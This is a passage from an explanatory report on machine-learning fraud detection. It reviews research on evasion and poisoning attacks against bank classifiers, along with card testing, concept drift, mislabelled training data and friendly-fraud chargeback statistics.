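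Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 payments a day with an average value of €150, and 60% of them are fraudulent. If it approves one in 50 at random, 20 go through, of which 12 are frauds that cost €1,800 a day, or about €660,000 a year. In return, the bank learns the outcomes of 7,300 payments a year that it would otherwise have blocked, including 2,920 from honest customers. Because each had a known one-in-50 chance of approval, it can stand for 50 blocked payments in training. Importance weighting needs known, non-zero probabilities like these, which feedback labels lack. The bank can also use these payments to test new models before relying on them.

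Tax and colleagues suggest approving payments first where the expected cost is low or the model is uncertain. If the bank in the example drew its 20 approvals only from payments under €50, it would lose at most €600 a day at the same fraud rate, but it would learn nothing about large frauds. A gang that noticed the policy could also keep its purchases under €50 to improve its chance of approval. Gangs could not exploit a purely random one-in-50 rule in this way, though a gang whose method the bank otherwise always blocks would succeed about once in 50 attempts. The bank can limit that by refusing further exploratory approvals on the same card.

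## What fraudsters can see, control and learn

A gang can exploit a weakness in a bank's update loop, such as its exploration policy, only if it can learn enough about that weakness. Security researchers use threat models to describe what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Threat models for fraud detection mostly concern evasion, in which a fraudster makes a fraudulent payment that the current classifier scores as genuine.

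### The threat model

Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), distinguish attackers by whether they want to get fraud past the detection system, disable it for customers and analysts, or extract private data from it. Card fraudsters mostly want to get fraud through, and they have to do it before the bank blocks the card.

To describe what a fraudster controls, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, split the features of a payment into three parts:

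x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The fraudster sets x_c, knows x_k but cannot change it, and does not know x_u. For a thief with stolen card details, the split looks roughly like this:

| Information | Can the thief set it? | Does the thief know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, time, merchant | yes | yes |
| Fixed card details, such as the brand | no | yes |
| Cardholder's past spending | only by adding payments | rarely |
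| Recent fraud at the merchant's terminal | hardly | no |
| Label the payment will receive | not directly | no |

The classifier uses all of these features together. A thief who orders a €200 phone chooses the shop, the amount and the hour, but does not know that the cardholder has never spent more than €40 online.

Carminati and colleagues also grade attackers by what they know about the bank's system:

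- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the trained model. An example is an intern at the bank who has collected all the information.
- A gray-box attacker knows how the bank computes its features, but not its training data, algorithm or trained model.
- A black-box attacker knows nothing about the system.

Security engineers usually plan for an attacker who knows everything, because any secret can leak. For card fraud, Lunghi and colleagues assume a less informed attacker. They accept that a skilled criminal could obtain almost any single piece of information, but doubt that many criminals could. They also note that the trained classifier's weights change over time. Regular retraining therefore protects the bank a little, because a stolen copy of the model goes out of date.

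After each attempt, the fraudster sees only an approval or a refusal. A refusal does not show whether the cause was a spending limit, a wrong security code, a blocking rule or a high fraud score. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the classifier scores payments after authorisation, so an approval shows only that the payment passed the terminal checks and the blocking rules. The fraudster finds out about the score later, when an investigator has blocked the card and the next payment fails. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, count this delay among the main obstacles for an attacker. A system that acts on the score while the customer waits, like Ant International's, gives a fraudster a faster and clearer answer.

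### Why methods built for images do not carry over

Most techniques for fooling classifiers come from research on image recognition. One of the simplest, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, changes an input x to

x* = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the classifier's error on x and the gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the error changes with each input. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. If ε is small enough, a person sees the same picture while the classifier names a different object.

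A fraudster cannot alter a payment by changing its features directly, because the bank computes those features and the fraudster can submit only a raw payment. Suppose a classifier uses the amount of a payment and the customer's total spending that day, including the payment. A method that changes features directly might give an amount of €40 and a total of €30, which no real payment can produce.

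Image attacks also rely on risk-free practice, since an attacker can send a classifier thousands of trial pictures before using one. Each trial payment, however, is itself a fraud, and the fraudster may lose the card. But fraudsters do not have to hide their changes from people, as most image attackers do. Investigators see only the few payments with the highest scores, so a fraud can look absurd to a person as long as its score stays low.

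In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the Fast Gradient Sign Method to the public two-day extract of European card payments. They attacked a logistic regression model whose details the attacker knew. At a perturbation size of ε = 2.2, the share of frauds caught fell from 92% to 56%, so the model missed about 35 more of the 98 frauds in the test set. But 28 of the extract's 30 features are principal components, which are anonymised mixtures of the original payment fields, and in the paper's printed example the attack moved all 28 by 2.2. A thief can lower the amount from 19.73 to 17.53, as the attack also did, but cannot choose the value of a principal component.

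In the same experiment, raising ε above 2.2 let no more frauds through, and Fok and colleagues suggest that the method has a maximum effect. In logistic regression, however, the weighted sum behind the score falls in proportion to ε, so a large enough ε should hide every fraud. Rounding is a more likely cause, because the computed gradient can round to zero when the model is almost certain of fraud, and the method then leaves the payment unchanged.

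Fok and colleagues report that their altered payments also misled a random forest. Carminati and colleagues found that this worked much less well on bank data. They altered frauds with three image methods to fool a neural network, which worked in 99%, 98% and 12% of cases, but the same frauds fooled a random forest trained on the same data in only 16%, 16% and 9%. Even this took large changes to the profile features, and they doubt that an attacker could find real bank transfers to produce them.

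### Evasion of bank transfer systems

In their main experiments, Carminati and colleagues worked with raw transfers instead. Their simulated attacker first trains a surrogate model, which imitates the bank's detector, on a set of bank transactions. The attacker has also used malware or phishing to get a month of the victim's history and the ability to make transfers in the victim's name. The attacker drafts transfers with different amounts and times, computes the profile features each would produce, and makes only those the surrogate accepts.

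The data contained about a million genuine transactions from a banking group, 548,833 from 2012–2013 and 470,801 from 2014–2015. The data included no real fraud, so the researchers added invented frauds, designed with the bank's experts, to train the detectors. They trained six detectors on data from October 2014 to January 2015, attacked them in February, and let each one flag the most suspicious 1% of transfers. The attacker followed three plans, each with 1,600 frauds in total: 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000.

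The table gives results for the black-box attacker, whose surrogate was a random forest trained on the older data. Each range covers the three plans, and the last column is the share of victims for whom the detector flagged at least one transfer.

| Detector | Ordinary invented frauds missed | Attack transfers that passed | Victims with a flagged transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
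| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Random forest trained on analysts' feedback | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer, in use at the bank | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

Carminati and colleagues summarise the evasion rate as 60% to 100%, though a few of their results were as low as 45%. These rates depend on the detector as well as the attack. Banksealer, a system that profiles each customer, already missed 89% of ordinary invented frauds, partly because the researchers kept the settings the bank's analysts had chosen. The attack did no better against it than ordinary fraud. The random forest shows the effect of the attack most clearly, because it missed 4% of ordinary frauds and about 60% of the attacker's.

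Yet the random forest also made the attack risky for the attacker. In the plan with 20 transfers per victim, the surrogate approved about 12, and 7% of victims had no flagged transfer. That share would have been under 1% if each of the 12 had a 63% chance of passing independently of the others, but transfers from one account tend to pass or fail together. The published losses overstate what a thief would keep, because they include transfers that passed after an earlier one was flagged, when a real bank would have blocked the account.

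Extra knowledge helped the attacker surprisingly little. Against the neural network, 85%, 89% and 88% of transfers passed in the three plans when the attacker knew nothing about the system, and 88%, 85% and 93% when the attacker knew how the bank computed its features. With complete knowledge the rate was 100% against every detector by design, because the surrogate was an exact copy of the detector and the attacker made only transfers that the copy accepted. A good detector still limited how many frauds this attacker could make. In the plan with small transfers, a copy of the random forest accepted 39% of the planned frauds, and a copy of the logistic regression accepted 99.5%.

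Carminati and colleagues do not present the method as practical. Banks guard their data closely, and a criminal who attacks a random forest has at most about a one-in-three chance of completing the attack on a single victim without being detected. The researchers had data from only one bank, and they acknowledge that real institutions retrain their models more flexibly. None of the detectors changed during the simulated attacks.

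### Reinforcement learning against card classifiers

Someone who buys a stolen card number usually has neither a month of the owner's history nor a bank's dataset. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that researchers have largely ignored attacks on card fraud detection, and FRAUD-RLA is one of the few attacks designed for it. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In each round, the program receives the known features of a card and proposes values for the features it controls. Its reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not.

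The program needs no data in advance, but it has to learn from the payments it attempts. Lunghi and colleagues therefore measure its success from the first attempt, so every payment refused while it is learning counts against it. The fraudster, like the bank, has to trade off exploration against exploitation. For comparison they used mimicry, which draws values from a statistical model of genuine payments and so needs a sample of them.

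They tested both methods on three kinds of data:

- simulated card payments, with summaries of each customer's and each terminal's history
- the public extract of real card payments, with randomly chosen features declared unknown or fixed
- artificial clusters of points, in an easy, an intermediate and a hard version

The detector was a random forest or a neural network, combined with a rule that rejected payments with extreme feature values. The table gives the average success rate over 4,000 attempts when the attacker had the least control. In the simulated payments, the attacker knew none of the customer and terminal summaries. In the other data, half of the features were unknown to the attacker and a quarter were fixed.

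| Data | FRAUD-RLA against random forest | Mimicry against random forest | FRAUD-RLA against neural network | Mimicry against neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated card payments | 28% | 26% | 97% | 33% |
| Real card payments, anonymised | 64% | 34% | 96% | 26% |
| Artificial points, easy | 3% | 3% | 96% | 2% |
| Artificial points, intermediate | 7% | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| Artificial points, hard | 61% | 37% | 87% | 33% |

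Random forests resisted attack far better than neural networks, although both caught ordinary fraud about equally well in most of the data. On the simulated card payments, the forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds and 28% of the attacker's, a modest difference for 4,000 attempts. The neural network missed 19% of ordinary frauds and almost all of the attacker's. Carminati and colleagues found the same ranking with a different attack, which makes this result more credible.

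Control over the features mattered as much as the choice of classifier. When the attacker could set every feature of the simulated payments, including the customer's history, mimicry got past the random forest 86% of the time, compared with 26% when the attacker could not set the history. The 64% on real card payments is harder to interpret because the attacker again controlled principal components. The features of the simulated payments have meanings, so their row of the table is a better guide to a real thief's position.

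The detectors in these experiments were harder to fool than a bank's in some ways and easier in others. Lunghi and colleagues trained them on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. On such data, the random forest for simulated payments had a precision of 95% and caught 82% of frauds, which implies that it also rejected about 4% of genuine payments. At 160,000 payments a day, that would mean nearly 7,000 false alarms. A bank has to be far more lenient, so more fraud would pass from the start. But the test detectors never changed and answered every attempt immediately, which makes it easier for a fraudster to learn what passes.

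Lunghi and colleagues state that FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any real system. It does not handle categorical features such as merchant type, and it does not account for limits on how often a card can be used or the delay before an investigator reacts. They call for tests in more realistic settings before anyone uses it to assess a bank's defences.

Evidence from real fraud suggests that most thieves know even less than the attackers in these experiments. In his doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) used industrial data to model fraudsters' payments as a function of what they might know, such as the card and its earlier transactions, and found that they have limited knowledge of the cards they steal. Earlier work had indicated that most fraudsters ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud on a card. The account warming at Ant International shows that some criminals do build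 up a history, but they use their own payments and do not need to know the customer's history.

### Card testing and other evidence from the field

Payment networks mostly report methods cruder than surrogate models, such as card testing, in which criminals make small payments to check whether stolen cards work. Visa tracks the automated form, called enumeration, in which software submits many card details to find valid ones. Digital Transactions (2026), a trade publication, describes enumeration as a reconnaissance stage.

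According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), Visa blocked 13% more separate enumeration attacks in the second half of 2025 than before, and losses linked to enumeration fell 16% from a year earlier. According to a Visa press release (2026), enumeration volume rose 35% over the year in the first half of 2026, while Visa blocked three times as many enumeration transactions as in the preceding six months. Losses from card details obtained this way fell 21.4%.

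The fall in losses may not last, because criminals often keep cards for a long time before using them. Visa's autumn 2025 *Biannual Threats Report* analyses card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces, BidenCash and B1ack's Stash. Between 85% and 93% of the exposed accounts had links to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa describes slow, careful stockpiling followed by very fast spending. Some of the cards tested in early 2026 may therefore cause losses only in 2027. A bank that retrains on the latest two months of payments no longer has the test payments in its training data when the spending begins.

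Criminals learn less from card testing than the experiments above assume. An approved €1 payment shows that the card number is valid and the card active, but gives little indication of how the classifier would score a €200 payment. Testing can also expose the criminal, because many attempts from one source form a pattern that no single cardholder produces. One of the rules in eBay's overlay checks for this pattern. Blocking such traffic risks refusing honest customers, and the spring 2025 edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes a review of the effect on legitimate activity before any block.

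The clearest field evidence of adaptation is that fraud moves when a defence improves. In Britain, it moved from counterfeit cards to remote purchases as chip technology spread. Visa reports a similar shift for the second half of 2025. Fraud involving device tokens, which replace the card number when a customer pays by phone, fell 9.6% from a year earlier. In the same period, Visa identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams, in which criminals persuade customers to make the payment themselves. A classifier struggles to recognise these payments because the device, location and person are all genuine. Visa concludes that attackers are moving to less-defended targets. Its totals are consistent with this, but they are not proof that the same criminals switched, and a larger team looking for scams would also find more of them.

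Visa found that in the first half of 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) had created no entirely new categories of fraud, but had helped criminals carry out existing attacks faster, more precisely and on a larger scale. The uses it lists include finding weaknesses, writing phishing messages and testing payment controls. In an earlier press release, from May, a senior risk manager at Visa (2026) said that AI had lowered the barrier to entry for fraud. Of these uses, automated testing of payment controls is closest to what FRAUD-RLA simulates, but a criminal may test controls just to find a shop that skips the security code. Visa also sells fraud protection, so it has a commercial interest in how the threat is described. The falling losses from enumeration at least suggest that faster attackers have not overcome the defences in that area.

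### How evasion becomes concept drift

Fraud can shift towards the methods a classifier misses most, even if no fraudster knows anything about the classifier. Suppose gangs make 300 fraudulent attempts a day, 100 with each of three methods. The bank stops 90% of the first kind, 50% of the second and 10% of the third, so 10, 50 and 90 frauds succeed. If gangs divide the next month's attempts in proportion to these successes, they make 20, 100 and 180 attempts a day. The number of successful frauds rises from 150 to 214 a day, although the classifier has not changed.

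The bank sees this as concept drift. The number of frauds has risen by 80% among payments that resemble the third method and fallen by 80% among those that resemble the first, so P(y | x) has changed for both. The classifier's own decisions caused the change. When enough labels have arrived, the bank retrains the classifier to catch the third method, but by then the classifier may be forgetting the first. After each update, fraud moves to methods that the classifier still misses or has forgotten. Some researchers model this as a repeated game between the bank and fraudsters.

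In the simulator of Soemers and colleagues, which contained this mechanism in its simplest form, XGBoost's precision collapsed although none of the surviving fraudsters had studied the model. This agrees with Lunghi's finding that individual fraudsters know little. The collapse also means that a bank should expect drift in response to its own updates, whether or not anyone is deliberately attacking the classifier.

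Retraining makes deliberate attacks harder because attackers' early attempts teach them about a model that the bank has since replaced. A gang making 30 attempts a day would need 133 days to make the 4,000 attempts in the FRAUD-RLA experiments, and a bank that retrained nightly would have replaced its classifier 133 times by then. If the gang lost a card with every refusal, it would also lose about 2,900 cards to the random forest, which stopped 72% of simulated frauds. Against the neural network, however, the program succeeded in 80% of its first 300 attempts, which the gang could make in ten days while losing about 60 cards. Even frequent retraining helps against an attack that fast only if the labels arrive within days.

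Lunghi and colleagues conclude that drift adaptation hinders attackers and can also help them. Frequent changes make the classifier harder to study, and a gang with few cards cannot work fast enough for the changes not to matter. But a retrained model can give too much weight to recent payments, including frauds that the previous model missed.

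## How missed frauds can corrupt a retrained model

If a fraudulent payment goes undetected and nobody reports it, the bank records it as genuine. This record immediately changes the customer's profile features, and it changes the classifier the next time the bank retrains the model. Both changes can make a larger fraud look more ordinary, so one successful fraud may make the next one easier.

A fraudulent payment that passes undetected is an evasion attack, and it also becomes a poisoning attack when the bank labels it legitimate and it enters the training data.

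### Profile features and training labels

Suppose a cardholder made ten online purchases last month, averaging €40, and the classifier compares each new payment with this average. A €200 order is then five times the average. If the classifier misses a €100 fraud, the average rises to about €45, and the €200 order is only 4.4 times as large. After a second €100 fraud, the average is €50 and the ratio is 4. The unchanged classifier will probably give the order a lower score because its input has changed. This profile channel acts as soon as the bank recalculates the average. It affects only one cardholder and fades when the two frauds are more than a month old.

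Missed frauds corrupt the training set because they are labelled as legitimate. Suppose the bank's training window contains 2,000 payments with similar features, made with many different cards, and 600 of them are frauds. The right score for such a payment is 0.3. If 300 of the frauds passed and nobody reported them, the data contain only 300 fraud labels, and the next classifier will learn a score of about 0.15. Halving the score took 300 missed frauds, whereas two were enough to shift the profile. The error has no effect until the bank retrains, but it then affects similar payments by every cardholder and lasts as long as the mislabelled payments stay in the window.

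Wrong labels and distorted spending averages can also reinforce each other. The bank trains its model on each payment's profile features, such as the customer's average spending, as they stood at the time of payment. Earlier missed frauds raise that average, so a later fraud looks more ordinary in the training data than it otherwise would. If the cardholder then disputes the charges and the bank corrects the labels but not the average, it will keep judging the customer partly by the thief's spending.

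### A simulated attack on an Italian bank

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated the whole cycle in what they believe to be the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. They used bank transfers, not card payments. Their two datasets held genuine online transfers by an Italian bank's customers, about 584,000 from December 2012 to September 2013 and about 471,000 from October 2014 to February 2015. For the later period they also had 627 transfers from real fraud cases. They generated synthetic frauds, using a procedure that banking experts had validated, until roughly 1% of transfers were fraudulent, nearly 70 times the fraud rate on European card payments.

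The researchers built six detectors:

- logistic regression
- a support vector machine, here a linear classifier like logistic regression
- a neural network
- a random forest
- XGBoost
- an "active learning" system, which combined the random forest with a network that looks for unusual transfers

Most inputs were profile features, such as the number and average size of a customer's transfers over periods from one hour to 30 days. The system calculated them from past transfers it had recorded as genuine, so the simulation contained both channels.

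The simulated attacker could watch the accounts of 30 randomly chosen customers and make transfers in their names, for example through malware. A surrogate model trained on the older data screened each planned transfer before it reached the bank's detector. If the detector flagged a transfer, the bank blocked the account and the attack on that victim ended. Otherwise the bank stored the transfers as genuine and retrained its model, and the attacker made more transfers. Paladini and colleagues simulated two months, with retraining every week or every two weeks. They tested a cautious, a medium and a greedy attack plan and averaged three runs of each setting.

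When the attacker had no knowledge or only partial knowledge of the system, the bank detected the attack on 53% to 91% of victims but still lost €41,995 to €388,342. An attacker with complete knowledge, whose surrogate was again an exact copy of the bank's detector, was never caught and stole up to €1,029,231.

The table gives the results for retraining every two weeks, and weekly retraining gave similar ones. Each range covers the three plans and, in the third and fourth columns, both lower levels of knowledge.

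| Detector | Genuine transfers flagged in an ordinary test | Victims on whom the bank caught the attack | Stolen with no or partial knowledge | Stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 83–90% | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 84–91% | €42,000–105,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 62–77% | €117,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
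| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 53–70% | €188,000–388,000 | €362,000–871,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 54–80% | €218,000–310,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 57–67% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |

The random forest and the active learning system held up best, and the two linear classifiers did worst. But the best two also raised the most false alarms on genuine transfers, and across all the detectors, more false alarms almost always went with lower losses. Part of their advantage may come from flagging more transfers. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Carminati and colleagues had every detector flag 1% of transfers, and a random forest still resisted evasion better than most others.

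All six detectors, like the test detectors in the FRAUD-RLA experiments, raised far more false alarms than a card issuer could handle. A realistic threshold would let more of the attacker's payments through.

Partial knowledge, meaning how the bank computed its features and when it retrained, gave the attacker no consistent advantage. It increased thefts under every plan only against the random forest, where the best result was €105,473, compared with €65,107 for an attacker who knew nothing. Complete knowledge had a much larger effect, multiplying thefts against the same forest by 4.7 to 6.3.

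### How much of the loss came from retraining

Paladini and colleagues retrained every detector weekly or every two weeks and did not run the attack against a frozen model, so the money stolen reflects the combined effects of ordinary evasion, shifted profiles and shifted training data. Evasion alone can account for a lot of it. Carminati and colleagues' detectors, which worked on similar bank data and never changed during the attack, let through 45% to 100% of the attacker's transfers.

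Paladini and colleagues cite the growth in thefts as a sign of poisoning. When the attacker had no or partial knowledge, the amount stolen rose by an average of 21% to 128% a week. But the attacker planned to take more after each success, so the thefts would also have grown against a model that was never retrained, as long as the larger transfers passed.

The timing of detections is also ambiguous. For logistic regression, half of the detected frauds occurred within the first 2.6 to 4.2 days, and 30% to 47% of victims were never protected. A classifier that learned to accept the attacker's transfers would produce this pattern, but so would one that missed fraud on certain customers' accounts from the start, because the attack continued only on accounts where the first transfers had passed.

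The training-set channel seems to have been weak, because few transfers were mislabelled. When the attacker had no or partial knowledge, the frauds that passed made up about 0.011% to 0.024% of all transfers, or roughly 55 to 115 frauds. Even 115 wrong labels, which took the attacker the full two months to insert, would equal only 2.4% of the roughly 4,850 correctly labelled frauds in the data. But 55 to 115 frauds spread over 30 victims means two to four each, enough to change a customer's averages noticeably. The profile channel therefore probably had more effect than retraining, although the mislabelled transfers may have resembled one another closely enough to influence the model more than their number suggests.

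Retraining may even have reduced the losses compared with a frozen model. The bank added each fraud it caught to its training data with the correct label, so the next model could learn from the attacker's failures. The published results are not enough to tell whether it did.

A bank with its own data could separate the effects of changing profiles and retraining with four runs against the same victims. Suppose, with invented figures, that thefts total €100,000 when both the model and the profiles are frozen, €160,000 when only the profiles change, €90,000 when only the model changes, and €155,000 when both change. The changed profiles would then have added €60,000 with the model frozen, and retraining would have saved the bank €10,000 with frozen profiles and €5,000 with changing ones.

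Ventura's master's thesis from the same research group, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, also does not include a frozen model. It tested eight detectors over eight weeks with 15 victims and a more capable attacker, who stole far more. With full knowledge, the attacker took up to €11.3 million when the bank retrained weekly, or about €750,000 per victim, from customers whose average transfer was about €1,800. Few accounts hold that much, and the fields that Paladini and colleagues list for the bank's data include no account balance that could have limited the simulated thefts. The totals are more useful for comparing detectors than for estimating what a bank could lose.

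Ventura's comparison contradicts Paladini and colleagues' earlier one. The support vector machine was the weakest detector in the earlier study, but in Ventura's it was usually among those that lost the least on domestic transfers. It also flagged 17.7% of genuine transfers, far more than any other detector. The active learning system, one of the two strongest in the earlier study, flagged only 0.9% and lost €10.6 million to an attacker with full knowledge. These results support the idea that a detector that flags transfers more readily resists attack better, whatever its type. Logistic regression is an exception, since it flagged 2.1%, more than most of the others, and lost the most in the same test. With only 15 victims, one additional detection changes the results noticeably. These two studies are not enough evidence for a bank to choose a type of classifier for its resistance to poisoning.

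### Victims who complain

Paladini and colleagues assume a victim is protected only if the bank's system detects a fraud. They consider this realistic because bank staff usually review only the transactions the system flags. But customers also check their accounts. An attacker with no or partial knowledge of the system took on average about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim, and most people would notice such a loss within two months.

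For cards, the assumption leaves out cardholders' disputes. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that these disputes lead to most fraud labels. A dispute normally ends the thief's use of the card, and investigators may also check the card's other recent payments and correct more labels. The harm to the retrained model therefore depends mainly on how many missed frauds the bank trains on before the disputes arrive.

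Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, 200 of them fraudulent, and misses 80 of the frauds. It trains on 30 days of payments, which include 2,400 missed frauds. The example assumes that disputes arrive as fast as fraud labels do at Ant International, where about two thirds had come in after 30 days and nearly all after 120. It also assumes a steady rate between the dates for which Han and colleagues give figures. The table shows how many missed frauds the bank would train on as genuine, rounded to the nearest ten.

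| When a payment enters the training data | Age of the payments used | Wrong labels if victims report every fraud | Wrong labels if victims overlook one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with no disputes at all | 0–30 days | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| At once, with labels corrected as disputes arrive | 0–30 days | 1,610 | 1,690 |
| After 30 days | 30–60 days | 590 | 770 |
| After 60 days | 60–90 days | 240 | 460 |
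| After 90 days | 90–120 days | 90 | 320 |

The first row matches the assumption in the simulation. Correcting the labels as disputes arrive removes about a third of the errors even if the bank does not wait, and waiting 30 days removes about three quarters. If victims overlook one fraud in ten, 240 wrong labels remain however long the bank waits.

The effect on a score follows from the share of frauds with the wrong label. If p is the true fraud rate among similar payments and m is the share of those frauds that the bank has labelled genuine, the labels imply a fraud rate of

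p × (1 − m)

Suppose all the missed frauds belong to one new method and 30% of payments that look like it are fraudulent. In the second row of the table, m is about 0.67, so the classifier learns a fraud rate of about 10% for these payments. A 30-day wait raises the learned rate to about 23%, and a 90-day wait raises it to about 29%.

Waiting means training on older data, and the newest payment in the last row is 90 days old. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes the same dilemma for fraudulent accounts. Waiting also does not prevent corruption through the profile channel, because the bank adds a payment to the customer's averages long before anyone could dispute it.

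Fraudsters can spoil labels without trying to. According to the same study, they may abandon a series of accounts as they search for a combination of account details that the model will accept. These accounts look fraudulent but have no activity that would justify closing them, so they may stay in the data labeled as genuine. Card testing could have a similar effect if a criminal makes a tiny payment that the cardholder overlooks, then never uses the card again.

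Many methods for training on unreliable labels assume that errors occur at random, or at a fixed rate for each class. Missed frauds do not fit this assumption. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) studies fraud by companies, where the hidden cases are found only among companies labelled honest, and the chance of an error depends on the company and those connected to it. In card data, the wrong labels are concentrated in the type of fraud that the current classifier recognises least, so a correction that uses one error rate for every payment cannot fix them.

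### Genuine purchases disputed as fraud

Genuine payments can also be mislabelled as fraud when customers deny having made them. In friendly fraud, cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves, often to get their money back while keeping the goods. Visa notes that they sometimes do this by accident, perhaps because they do not recognise a shop's name on the statement.

Nobody knows how common friendly fraud is, and most of the estimates come from companies that sell payment or dispute services. Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026) surveyed merchants, who attributed 43.8% of their chargeback losses to friendly fraud. The company considers this too low, citing 75% of all chargebacks from Visa's data and 86% from its own. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) adds that more than 250 merchants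 responded and that 83.4% of the largest ones had seen friendly fraud increase. Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number* (2026) lists much lower figures, about 20% of fraudulent disputes according to Visa and 22% of chargebacks according to Juniper Research.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Chargebacks include complaints about goods that never arrived or did not match their description, which a careful bank would not record as fraud. According to Financial IT's *£3.5Bn Claimed by Friendly Fraudsters Over 12 Months* (2026), the payment company emerchantpay estimated that 7.9 million people in the UK had disputed a legitimate purchase within a year and that banks had refunded 6.5 million of them a total of £3.5 billion. That is almost six times the £594.9 million that UK Finance reports for all fraud losses on British cards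 in 2025. If the estimate is roughly right, most of these disputes cannot have been counted in the fraud statistics. False claims therefore probably make up a much smaller share of fraud labels than of chargebacks.

Even a modest share of falsely disputed purchases could matter, because the usual remedy for class imbalance keeps all of them in the training data but discards most missed frauds. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' random forests, each tree trains on all the payments labelled as fraud and an equally large random sample of those labelled as genuine. Suppose one day's data contain 200 payments labelled as fraud, 40 of them genuine purchases with false disputes, and 99,800 payments labelled as genuine, 40 of them missed frauds. Each tree receives all 40 falsely disputed purchases, a fifth of its fraud examples, but only about one tree in thirteen receives any missed frauds.

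In such a forest, missed frauds do harm mainly because they are absent from the fraud examples. False disputes add ordinary purchases to those examples, so the trees learn to treat some ordinary purchases as fraud, which would lead to more false alarms. If customers make most of their false disputes against a few types of merchant, the bank may start refusing honest customers at such merchants.

Direct measurements of this effect on card data are hard to find, but two experiments come close. *SpamDam* (2024) tested an attack on a spam-text detector that learns from messages people report on social media. The attacker's scattered false reports of harmless messages as spam lowered recall by at most 1.60% and hardly changed precision or the false-positive rate. Fraud labels are much rarer than ordinary payments, however, so the same number of false reports would have a larger effect on a card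 model.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) studied false fraud labels that a company creates itself. Payments that a model classifies as fraud never get a verified label, so companies commonly use the model's verdicts to train the next one. The paper simulated this on a fraud dataset by retraining a model monthly for four rounds and keeping its false alarms in the data as frauds. The gap in false-alarm rates between groups of people tended to widen as the errors accumulated, even though the model had been adjusted for fairness. These labels do more harm than scattered false reports because they repeat the model's own mistakes. If a model wrongly flags a certain kind of customer, the next model trains on data that seems to confirm the mistake.

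Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 and Mastercard's First-Party Trust were designed to help merchants contest false disputes. Datos Insights' *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (2025) reports that 93% of merchants that used the Visa programme found it effective at avoiding liability. However, adoption remains relatively low among financial institutions, which train the card issuers' models. A merchant's successful defence improves the training data only if the issuer also changes the transaction's label.

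A fraudster could in theory file false disputes to damage a model. Lunghi and colleagues explain in their 2023 overview that attackers can make a system unusable for everyone by driving up its false alarms. But a card thief gains little from that, and each false dispute requires a cardholder whom the bank can identify. Bad labels are more likely to come from ordinary customers who want a refund.

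### Deliberate poisoning of live systems

In the same overview, Lunghi and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to poison a fraud detection system in production, even for many fraudsters working in parallel, because such systems process so many payments. They therefore concentrate on evasion. But they add that an attacker may need fewer payments because retraining gives more weight to recent ones.

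For missed frauds to make up the same share of a stream of 160,000 card payments a day as in the Italian simulation, an attacker would need roughly 1,100 to 2,300 frauds to pass in two months, or 18 to 38 a day. A large gang could perhaps manage that. However, the card data from 2014–2015 contained about 440 frauds a day, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' best method led investigators to fewer than 40 defrauded cards a day. Ordinary missed fraud would therefore contaminate the training data far more than the gang's would, unless the gang concentrated on one type of payment.

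*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, warns that criminals could insert carefully designed fraudulent transactions into the training data of fraud detection systems. Its strongest result on such poisoning comes from image recognition, where one attack reduced a model's accuracy on a standard set of small pictures from 92.3% to 65.1%. In a similar attack on malware detectors, described in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered files so that antivirus programs mislabelled them. Detectors trained on those labels misclassified an average of 92.08% of the chosen targets, although the altered files for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data.

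None of these works documents a deliberate attempt to poison a live card fraud system. Paladini and colleagues and Ventura simulated their attacks on stored bank transfers, and Lunghi and colleagues discuss poisoning only as a possibility. This absence of cases is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because banks rarely publish details of attacks on their models, and a deliberately planted fraud looks like any other missed fraud in a bank's data. A bank could notice that its new model had become worse at recognising a certain type of payment without being able to tell whether anyone had intended this.

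Corruption through customer profiles is better documented. In the account warming at Ant International, fraudsters deliberately manipulate the customer history that a live system relies on, and this works even against a model that never retrains.

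## Update speed and how far an attacker can shift a model

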